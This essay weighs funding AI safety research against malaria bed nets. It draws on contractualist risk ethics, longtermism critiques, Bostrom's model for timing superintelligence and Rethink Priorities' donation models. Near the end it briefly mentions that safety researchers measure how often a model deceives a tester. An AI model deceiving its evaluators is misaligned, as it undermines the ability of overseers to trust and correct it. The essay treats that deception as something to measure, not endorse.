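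Frick's view also protects children from malaria less well than it seems to. Suppose a patient in Toronto will certainly die without a treatment that costs $1 million. Spending the same money on bed nets would save 200 people, but would raise each recipient's chance of survival by at most 0.3 percentage points. On Frick's view, the patient therefore has a far stronger claim than any recipient, and a donor should pay for the treatment. Curran notes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that many public health policies also give small benefits to a great many people.

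### All or nobody

The ex post view supports nets much more strongly. Spending $1 billion on nets will almost certainly save many people's lives, and each of those people has a claim as strong as the Toronto patient's, even though we can't name them.

Curran argues that the ex post view does not favour AI safety research, though the same reason might seem to apply. In her main example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Each of those people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance, saving 50 people in expectation.

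The catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, and the philanthropist's gift will almost certainly make no difference. Curran therefore treats the citizens as having 100 million claims to life, each discounted by 99.99995%, which makes each far weaker than a patient's claim. If each citizen's risk were separate, about 50 more of them would live, and the philanthropist could point to those 50 people when explaining to the ten patients why he hadn't helped them.

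She intends the example as an objection to longtermism, but the citizens in it are alive now, so the objection applies equally to a donor who ignores future generations and funds AI safety because it seems to save living people cheaply.

Taken strictly, though, the ex post view would require a contractualist donor to treat one patient who is sure to die without treatment rather than eliminate a 10% chance of human extinction, a conclusion almost nobody could accept. There is a 90% chance that eliminating the risk would save nobody, so each person's claim is weaker than the patient's.

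Many philosophers prefer partial aggregation, which lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one if they are strong enough to be relevant to it. Curran uses Alex Voorhoeve's test of relevance. A smaller harm is relevant only if a person may refuse to suffer it even when suffering it would spare someone else the larger one. Nobody may let another person die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against deaths.

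Curran applies the test to a man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He would be wrong not to cross, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. Curran concludes that tiny risks are not relevant to large ones, and that partial aggregation also favours the ten patients.

The choice between nets and research is closer. On the cautious estimate, it would probably be wrong for a person to refuse to take a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about the risk of driving 5,000 miles, to spare a child a 1 in 340 risk, so nets take priority. On the hopeful estimate, the person's risk is 1 in 2,000, and refusing seems permissible. The 8.2 billion claims for research can then be added together. This reasoning assumes the ex ante view. Ex post, nets save people from certain death, and it is much less clear whether someone may refuse to take a 1 in 2,000 risk to do that.

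Partial aggregation is the most plausible of these views, but it doesn't settle the choice until we know how much the research achieves. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that once contractualists allow for risk, they can't avoid trade-offs in which numbers count. Almost everything we do carries some risk, so the problem extends beyond AI to most of ordinary life.

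### Volcanoes

Curran tests her argument on a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. A government can pay either for engineering that removes the danger or for treatment that saves one patient, Donald. The volcano case has the same structure as an AI catastrophe, so a contractualist seems bound to choose to treat Donald. Curran admits that this would be hard to accept.

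She suggests two solutions. First, a government that protects many places against many disasters can expect to save lives eventually, so it can justify the whole programme even if each project will probably save nobody. Second, engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives in an earthquake, so the chance that a building will save someone grows the longer it stands. In her view, efforts to shape the far future have no such record, and waiting longer doesn't make them more likely to work.

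AI safety research currently falls on the wrong side of this line because nobody has shown that it would work in the emergency it is meant for. But the line depends on what researchers know, and a method that reliably kept dangerous systems under control would be much more like an earthquake-resistant building. Curran doesn't think she has fully rescued contractualism. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently require us to stop the train and also allow us to guard against catastrophes.

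### The duty of rescue

Many people who give humanitarian aid in emergencies such as famines, floods and wars rely on the duty to save someone in immediate danger when doing so requires little sacrifice. Most people recognise this duty in Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. When a mine collapse trapped 33 miners in Chile in 2010, few people asked whether the money for drilling would have saved more lives elsewhere.

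The duty to rescue gives a donor a reason to pay for emergency food or to treat a child who already has malaria. It gives a weaker reason to buy bed nets, which go to families before anyone falls ill. A donor who thinks rescue comes first should therefore fund humanitarian aid before bed nets or AI safety, even if nets save more lives per dollar.

But we owe strangers more than rescue. A town that spent all its money on pulling people out of the river would have more drownings than one that also paid for a fence. People also tend to help those they notice, so an earthquake on the news attracts money that a slow epidemic doesn't. The example of the opaque boxes suggests that this is a mistake, because a child doesn't matter less when we can't see who she is.

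AI safety research resembles the fence, except that nobody knows whether the research will work. Still, a small donor who feeds a starving child instead gives up almost no safety for herself or anyone else, because her gift to the research would have lowered each person's risk by only a tiny amount. If we compare one person's claim with another's, she has no reason to feel that she has let anybody down.

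### Neglect by repetition

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer worries less about a single gift to AI safety instead of bednets than about everyone repeatedly making that choice. If longtermists always fund whatever does the most good per dollar, and causes that protect the far future always rank highest, the people who most need help now will keep losing out. Over time, she argues, rich people could abandon poor countries altogether.

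One repair is to require that longtermists not seriously harm people alive today. Longtermists usually answer that their giving takes nothing from anyone. Hupfer compares this giving to a law that never mentions a minority but gradually sends resources elsewhere, leaving the minority much worse off ten years later. She thinks one could reasonably say that the law seriously harmed them.

She then argues that the repair fails even if longtermists accept this. If they must never cause serious harm, they can't keep giving priority to the future, and longtermism collapses. If very high stakes can override the ban, tens of trillions of possible lives will always override it. She dismisses several other principles in her full article. Longtermists must then either accept the neglect or find a new principle that sometimes puts present people first without giving up the core of their view.

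Her comparison with the law works best for money that people already rely on. A foundation that stopped paying for nets in the Congo would leave families without protection they had reason to expect, and it is fair to call that harm. A new donor who gives to AI safety fails to help those families but takes nothing from them.

The claim that the stakes will always be high enough depends on the largest estimates of the future. In Thorstad's model with a constant 20% risk, $100 for AI safety does only about twice as much good as $100 for nets, and a ban on serious harm could easily outweigh that advantage. Diminishing returns on safety spending would also eventually make nets the better choice.

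In *Caring about the future doesn't mean ignoring the present*, an online exchange among effective altruists, one participant thinks the two kinds of work hardly compete, because most of the movement's money goes to present needs and most of its careers to the future. Another answers that caring about the future does mean giving the present lower priority, and that people should admit the real sacrifices this involves. Hupfer warns about what would happen if longtermism became widespread, so a fairly even division of money today doesn't refute the warning.

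### Justice and who decides

Other critics object to comparing charities at all. In a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan complained that effective altruists ask what one person can do with her money but do not challenge the institutions that keep people poor. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that effective altruism diverts money from movements for social change. She thinks it can raise so much because it suits the economic and political systems that cause the suffering. In her view, longtermism makes this worse by making present problems seem small next to the number of possible future people.

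Much of this applies to bed nets too. A net doesn't cancel a country's debts or change who owns its land, so a donor who agrees with Srinivasan and Crary has a reason to fund political movements instead of bed nets or AI safety. She would still need some idea of what her money would change, and the evidence for that is often as weak as it is for AI safety.

However, a comparison of benefits leaves out what people are owed as a matter of justice. If I owe my neighbour $100, I can't settle the debt by giving the money to someone who needs it more. If rich countries have made other people poor, for example through colonial rule or carbon emissions, they owe those people compensation. The money they owe isn't theirs to give to AI safety, however much good it would do there.

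In the Carnegie Council essay *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach worry more about who gets to decide what people should sacrifice now for the future. They imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm today and might wipe out humanity later. He could fund thinkers who talk about extinction, so that the public believes somebody is dealing with the big danger and governments don't regulate the smaller ones. They observe that institutes working on the extreme risks of AI get much of their money from people building it, while researchers studying the harm AI does now struggle to get funding.

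This is a good reason to ask who pays for a piece of research and whether they can stop its publication. But the research can still be useful, because a method that keeps an AI system under control works whatever its funder wanted. Kaspersen and Wallach agree that preventing technology from destroying humanity is a good aim that may need more money. They also want international rules for AI, and some AI safety donors fund work on such rules.

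Longtermists have begun to take institutions more seriously. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the usual case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. That seems right for AI, because governments, unlike donors, can make safety rules binding. Focusing on institutions also partly answers Kaspersen and Wallach's question, since voters can remove a government that asks too much of them.

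People who care about the far future also seem to care about people alive today. In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) studied 4,032 participants and found concern for both. But Hupfer and Crary are criticising where the money goes, and a donor can care deeply about poor people without giving them any.

### Do very high stakes create a duty?

Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion holds even for people who reject utilitarianism. Most of us believe we may not do certain things for the greater good, and may sometimes put ourselves and our families first. But both the prohibitions and the permissions weaken as the stakes rise. I should normally keep a promise to meet a friend, but not if keeping it means leaving an injured stranger by the road. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, and the best option involves no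 serious wrongdoing and no great personal sacrifice, we ought to choose something close to the best. A donor who picks AI safety over bed nets violates nobody's rights and gives up no more money than if they had picked the nets.

The argument works against someone who says she is free to give wherever she likes, but it is much weaker against a contractualist because it measures the stakes by adding up benefits. The bystander has to stop the train even if it carries so many passengers that the stakes of stopping it, added up this way, are enormous.

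In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen also rejects the idea that high stakes override our other duties and permissions in this way. He then raises the non-identity problem. If safety research prevents a long AI dictatorship, the people of 2300 will live far better than the dictator's subjects would have, but they will be different people, so the research won't have made any of them better off. Many people think we have a strong duty to help someone who would otherwise suffer, but a weaker reason, if any, to bring about a happier population instead of a less happy one.

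Curran's objection doesn't depend on this. She assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as we do, and argues that those claims are weak because we can do so little for any one of them. A longtermist who wants to show that we have a duty to fund AI safety has to answer both Curran and Mogensen.

Rejecting longtermism on principle is also hard to defend. Wilkinson finds that critics who say it would be false even if we had promising ways to help enormous numbers of future people have to accept some very implausible claims. He thinks it is more promising to question the factual claims, such as how much we can do. The choice between nets and research also depends on the facts, because the moral theories people find easiest to believe give a different answer at 0.001 points than at 0.05.

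### The poor would die too

Supporters of AI safety often reply to these critics that a catastrophe would kill the world's poor along with everyone else. They are right, and Mogensen's difficulty doesn't apply to people who already exist. But this doesn't show that AI safety is a good way to help the poor.

GiveWell's $276 million grant for mosquito nets in Congo, a country of roughly 110 million people, should prevent about 67,000 deaths. The same money spent on AI safety would save about 300 Congolese in expectation on the cautious estimate, and about 15,000 on the hopeful one. If the Congolese could choose how to spend the money for their own protection, they should choose nets on either estimate.

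The research would also protect people everywhere else. On the cautious estimate it would save about 23,000 lives worldwide, so nets do better even for a donor who doesn't care where people live. On the hopeful estimate it would save about 1.1 million. A donor could still prefer nets because the Congolese are much worse off than most of the people the research would protect, but she would have to count each Congolese life more than 20 times as heavily as a life elsewhere.

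## Bostrom's case for building superintelligence sooner

A donor who puts living people first has to weigh the harm AI might do them against what they would lose if it came later. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might find treatments that prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when launching one would be best for people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste*, he had counted future generations and thought even a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile. When he counts only existing people, the best delay is usually a few years or none, and even a high risk of killing everyone can be worth taking.

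Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it she will die before long, and if it succeeds she gains many years of better health.

### Forty years or 1,400

World life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

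(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97%. The table shows how this limit changes if people gain only 20 years, or if life after the launch is also better.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The exact lifespan matters little, since even 200 years would give a limit of 80%. But the calculation compares launching today with never launching, and almost nobody recommends either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they expect it to kill everyone, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

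### How long to wait

Safety research could make a later launch of superintelligence less dangerous, but some people would die while they waited. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Suppose a launch now has a 50% risk of failure, and research removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year then raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have given them a 50% chance of a very long life. Their deaths lower the average person's chance of a very long life by about 1.25 points, which is less than the 5 points gained, so waiting is worthwhile. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the gain is half a point and people should launch at once.

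His formula for the best date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m₁* is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. These are some of the delays he finds.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
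| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, because people die waiting for little improvement if progress is slow, and a few years are enough to remove most of the danger if it is fast. The longest delays come at intermediate rates, where each year still adds a useful amount of safety and the work takes many years.

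Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76%. Bostrom gets the higher rate by assuming that a person's chance of dying is the same every year, regardless of age. If his formula uses the actual death rate, and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, they should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months, though slightly less than 11 because today's population will die faster as it ages. If the risk is already 5%, they should still launch now. This correction, which is not in the paper, weakens the claim that the best delays tend to be modest.

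### Discounting and better lives

If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The greatest risk worth taking, if research makes no progress, then falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also considers the possibilities that life is twice as good after the launch and that people value additional years less when they already expect many. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for research that removes a tenth of the risk each year.

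| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life is also twice as good after the launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Additional years also count for less | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

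Discounting has a much larger effect when research is slow. If the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, people should never launch.

The launch is still risky after these delays. On the assumptions in the last row, people who start with a 50% risk wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

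### Richer or longer-lived

How much risk people should accept from AI also depends on whether it would make them richer or let them live longer. Bostrom cites *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by Charles Jones, the economist who later estimated how much to spend on AI safety. Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner runs it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts far more total risk.

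A simpler gamble, which is not Jones's, shows why. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or makes them ten times richer. A life worth $10 million, with 40 years left and $56,000 of consumption a year, makes each year of life worth about 4.5 times what the person consumes in it. The largest acceptable risk is then

1 − (value of life now ÷ value of life after success)

Growiec and Prettner's θ measures how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. If θ is 2, becoming ten times richer raises the value of a year from 4.5 to 5.4, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 4.5/5.4, or 17%.

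| θ | Ten times richer | Ten times richer, with twice as many years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 10% | 55% |

In the middle column, θ changes the answer by more than a factor of three, but in the last column it has little effect. People who already have enough to eat gain little from more goods but can still gain a great deal from more years of life. Someone who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

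### A pause at the end

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, and Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Until a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

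One of Bostrom's scenarios assumes that the technology is five years away and that research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then slowly again. The best pause after the system is built lasts about nine months if the risk is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. A planner who could skip the five-year wait would do so in both cases, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly and then be ready to slow down once it exists.

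The rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions, and most of the advice depends on them. If researchers need years of earlier work to know what to test, hurrying to the final stage would cut short the time for that work.

Safety tests improve the plan because people can launch early if the results are good and wait if they aren't. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures show that the system is very dangerous. The tests help only if whoever controls the launch is willing to stop when the system fails them.

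If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, fewer people would die while it was delayed. In one scenario, the capable system already exists and the risk is 50%. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as that system existed, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate of 1.5%. A donor who wants more time for safety research therefore has some reason to fund research on ageing.

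### The old, the sick and the poor

A 30-year-old American has a 0.13% chance of dying this year. If delaying superintelligence by a year made its launch even one percentage point safer, the delay would be well worth it to her. It wouldn't be worth it to a 90-year-old man with a one in six chance of dying this year. Bostrom thinks people who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Some of them also won't live long enough to see a safer one.

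Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Giving badly off people priority would make the best date for building superintelligence earlier. Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Bostrom considers one way of measuring disadvantage that would make the best delay much longer. On this view, an early death is terrible but years beyond about seventy add little to a life, so young people would have the most to lose from a hasty launch. He answers that old age seems to offer little now because of pain, illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. Even today, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

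That answers the cup example well, but the argument from priority also assumes that poor people would get the treatment. Children still die of malaria because they lack a net that costs about $5. If rejuvenation reached the rich first and the poor decades later, an early launch would expose everyone to the same danger but give the poor much less of the benefit. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of which countries would gain most.

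### Paying for research is not the same as buying time

Under Bostrom's assumptions, cutting the risk of universal death by one percentage point saves 82 million living people in expectation. Delaying superintelligence by a year leads to up to 62 million more deaths, if its arrival would have ended nearly all ordinary deaths at once. For a donor who counts only people alive today, a one-point cut in risk is therefore worth a delay of about 16 months. *Astronomical Waste*, which also counts future people, puts the figure at 10 million years.

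On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion of AI safety research saves 82,000 living people in expectation, about as many as die worldwide in 12 hours. On the hopeful estimate, it saves 4.1 million, about as many as die in 24 days. If the research delayed a safe and successful launch of superintelligence for longer than the corresponding period, the delay would lead to more deaths than the research prevented. But most research doesn't delay a launch, and some might let people launch sooner with the same confidence.

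A donor can want much more safety research and still oppose a ten-year pause. In Bostrom's model, lowering the risk on any given launch date always helps existing people, while moving the date may help or harm them. Research can also change which date is best. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the yearly reduction in risk from 1% to 10% increases the best wait from zero to nine years, and raising it again to 50% shortens the wait to four.

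A donor who funds a campaign to slow AI has to show what the extra time would achieve. If the donor counts only the living, each year of delay would have to reduce the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. The donor also needs reason to think that the pause would go roughly as planned, and Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively when the ban ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or need a police apparatus that outlasted it.

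Bostrom is less worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But such leads are now only a few months. A treaty could allow a longer pause, with a greater danger of secret cheating or of a ban that nobody can lift. He allows that a failed campaign for a pause could still do some good if governments funded safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

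A longtermist can more easily ignore the 62 million deaths a year than the ways a pause could fail, because a badly designed pause could increase the risk of extinction as well as delay the benefits. Policies with other stated aims can also slow AI. Export controls on chips probably do so somewhat, so a donor who pays to enforce them has to decide whether she wants that effect.

### What the model leaves out

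Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, but people also love their parents, who have less time left. He concedes that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not carried out.

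The reply about parents is reasonable, but leaving out the value people place on humanity's survival is a serious gap. How much including it changes the answer depends on how people value very long lives. Suppose a woman counts humanity's survival as worth ten more years of life to her. In the simplest model, the greatest risk she should accept falls only from 97% to 96%, because ten years is small next to the 1,400 she could live. With 3% discounting, the greatest acceptable risk falls from 44% to 34%, or to about 11% if she counts survival as worth 100 years instead of ten.

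Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people value extreme longevity that much. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 to live to 1,000, and would find it bizarre to be asked. This is a guess rather than a survey finding, but the burden of proof should be on anyone who wants to risk other people's lives for a benefit they haven't asked for.

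Another commenter points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. If they had, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The model would not have justified risking the world for an alchemist's elixir, which had no real chance of working. But it would have justified that risk for any elixir with more than about a 3% chance of success, which is hard to accept.

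The sharpest objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the fraction of people who die. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. If chance decides who lives, everyone can expect 3% of 1,400 years, or 42, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without it. Under the simple model, building it would therefore be worthwhile, but almost everyone would be horrified. Yet this outcome is arguably better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, because some people would certainly survive to continue the species.

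Bostrom has answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. He adds that some people care about how unequal the results are. These are fair points, but in making them he concedes that a rise in average life expectancy can't justify a launch by itself. The objection resembles Rüger's case against Frick, since a gamble that looks good to each person beforehand can still kill most of them.

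The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Living under the entrenched dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe could be worse, especially if its subjects lived for 1,400 years. Even a small chance of that would reduce how much risk is worth taking.

Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anybody builds a superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom's paper for not discussing this. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but that studying the odds can still help her choose. But a patient can refuse surgery, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, including the healthy 20-year-olds who would rather wait.

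Bostrom also says there that he would not defend the focus on existing people as correct, or as a view he would "all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and is worth studying separately for that reason. In the paper, he says that it supports no particular policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. Philosophers often work out what a view implies without accepting it, and Bostrom did the same in 2003 for a view about future generations. The danger is that people will repeat the slogan about harbours without the assumptions behind it. Anyone who uses the slogan to argue for speed should have to defend those assumptions too.

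## What money spent on safety research achieves

The launch date Bostrom calculates as best shifts by years depending on how quickly research removes the danger, a rate he had to assume. The other calculations depend on similar guesses, and Greaves and MacAskill's is nearly a thousand times Jones's baseline. For a donor who counts only living people, $1 billion of safety research would have to lower the risk by about 0.0024 percentage points to do as much good as the same money spent on malaria nets, and nobody has measured whether it does.

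### How Rethink Priorities models a grant

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, released a model that lets donors enter a range instead of a single guess for each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction, the fraction of that risk a project would remove, and the size of the future population. The model then draws 150,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculates a result for each set.

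The model also randomly selects what happens in each simulated future. Often the money achieves nothing, either because no catastrophe comes in the next few decades or because one comes despite the project. Sometimes the project prevents extinction, and sometimes it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of raising the risk. It also considers it implausible that any single project, even one costing a billion dollars, would remove a significant part of a threat.

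These rare successes and failures make the results very unstable. Suppose $1 billion prevents a catastrophe in one future out of 50,000 and causes one in 100,000, for a net effect of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.001 percentage points. In a batch of 150,000 futures, the project will on average prevent three catastrophes and cause one and a half. But in about one batch in six, it will by chance cause more than it prevents, and will look harmful although it does twice as much good as harm. Rethink Priorities had this problem with its own model. When it allowed for a long future, the average value of existential risk projects swung between positive and negative between runs, and settled only after billions of draws.

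In Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, work on existential risk has by far the highest expected value in the long run once the estimates settle. That ranking depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space, and those inputs would favour any project that lowered the risk at all. The model's default settings stop at a thousand years. A commenter on the forum post *Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* thought this was far too short for a longtermist and several times too long for someone making the common-sense case.

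The model also draws each input independently of the others. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity settles space quickly, their expected value might be massively negative. Such a link is plausible for AI, because a badly chosen safety project might help build the same systems that could make fast settlement possible.

### AI against global health in the newer model

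In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The model scores whole funds, including GiveWell's and an AI fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. For each fund, it multiplies the benefits in each of six time periods by the weight a donor gives that period, then adds the results.

The table comes from a worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which uses data from March 2026. The example's donor counts only benefits to humans and gives benefits more than 500 years away a tenth of the weight of present ones.

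| Fund | Plain expected value | With the most optimistic outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy (Longview) | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI (Longview) | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

On plain expected value, the AI fund beats GiveWell by a factor of more than 10²⁵, though it does only a tenth as well as the biosecurity fund. GiveWell would catch up only if a donor cut the weight given to the far future from a tenth to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Any nonzero weight a person would realistically enter therefore puts the AI fund ahead of GiveWell, and a weight of zero excludes the far future altogether.

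In the right-hand column, Rethink Priorities gives full weight to a fund's outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly reduces the weight to zero at the 99.9th. GiveWell's result barely changes because its outcomes vary little, but the AI fund's result falls from excellent to disastrous.

The $1 billion project shows why. It prevents a catastrophe in one future out of 50,000, so its successes all lie above the 99.9th percentile, and the rule ignores them. The catastrophes it causes are just as extreme but lie at the other end of the distribution, where the rule counts them in full. A negative score is therefore poor evidence that the project does harm. In the comments on the launch post, Michael St Jules mentions a version that discounts extreme results in both directions. Under that version, the project would score zero, and GiveWell would still score higher, but only because its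 benefits are likely.

A more worrying fact, which Rethink Priorities doesn't discuss in the example, is that the AI fund's positive score is a small difference between two very large numbers. In units of 10³¹, the fund scores 0.11 when everything counts and −2.7 without most of its best outcomes, so those outcomes must contribute about 2.8 and everything else about −2.7. If the harm were about 4% greater, the fund would score below zero even for a donor who didn't mind risk. For the biosecurity fund, the best outcomes contribute about 1.17 and everything else about −0.05.

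Donors who fear causing harm can choose another setting, which multiplies every harmful outcome by five. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* explains this setting. Under it, a project that prevents two catastrophes for each one it causes gets a negative score, and would have to prevent more than five to get a positive one.

Suppose a donor is torn between these attitudes, 80% inclined to discount the best outcomes and 20% inclined to use expected value without adjustment. If she divides $10 million between the two views in those proportions, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If she instead averages the scores with the same weights, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than 20,000. The AI fund gets nothing under either method, and its average score is about −2 × 10³¹.

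At launch, Rethink Priorities' model took a flat 40% off every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said in the comments that he chose 40% after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. Raising the discount to 90% sent hardly any more money to AI, since lowering the value of other funds doesn't persuade a cautious donor to accept a long shot. Rethink Priorities has since changed the model. According to its *Methodology*, a donor can now set a multiplier for how AI will change each fund's results. She can also say separately how much she expects a fund's effects to fade and how clueless she thinks we are about whether they are good.

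None of these changes supplies the missing measurement. The *Methodology* page calls the amount by which particular projects can reduce extinction risk "an uncertain assumption", which the staff fill in with experts' help. The page for Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* adds that the split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear work deserves less confidence than the rest. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview, whose fund it is scoring. Donors still have to guess how much AI safety work reduces extinction risk before they can use the model to see what that guess implies.

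### Trials for nets, judgement for AI

Researchers tested malaria nets in randomised trials in several African countries. They randomly chose which communities would get nets first, then counted how many children died in each group. Because the choice was random, a large difference in deaths between the groups was very probably due to the nets.

GiveWell still has to judge whether nets work as well today and what other funders would have done, but it starts from quantities that people have counted. For a medicine programme in Togo, GiveWell estimates a cost of $12 per child treated and $6,500 per life saved, or about 540 children treated for each death prevented. Someone who doubts that figure can check how many children got the medicine and how many usually die. As of May 2026, GiveWell funds only programmes that are at least six times as cost-effective as its benchmark (GiveWell, 2026).

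Nobody could run a controlled trial of AI safety research. Suppose the risk from AI is 5% and $1 billion of research lowers it to 4.95%. Detecting that difference by ordinary statistical standards would take about three million worlds with the money and three million without it.

Funders report what they can count. Longview Philanthropy says it directed over $50 million in 2025 and has supported more than 50 projects to reduce catastrophic risks. JulianHazell (2026) claims in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting useful organisations and careers that would not otherwise exist. That may well be true, and it is the right sort of claim because it is about what the money changed. But it comes from inside the profession, and a new organisation does not in itself reduce risk. The closest thing to a funder's estimate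 of what such grants achieve is Muehlhauser's opinion that 80,000 Hours had overestimated it.

Safety researchers can measure progress on particular failures. For example, they can count how often a model deceives a tester, change how they train it, and count again. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) mitigated ten target failures. Results like this are evidence that effort makes a difference, and better evidence than an expert's opinion.

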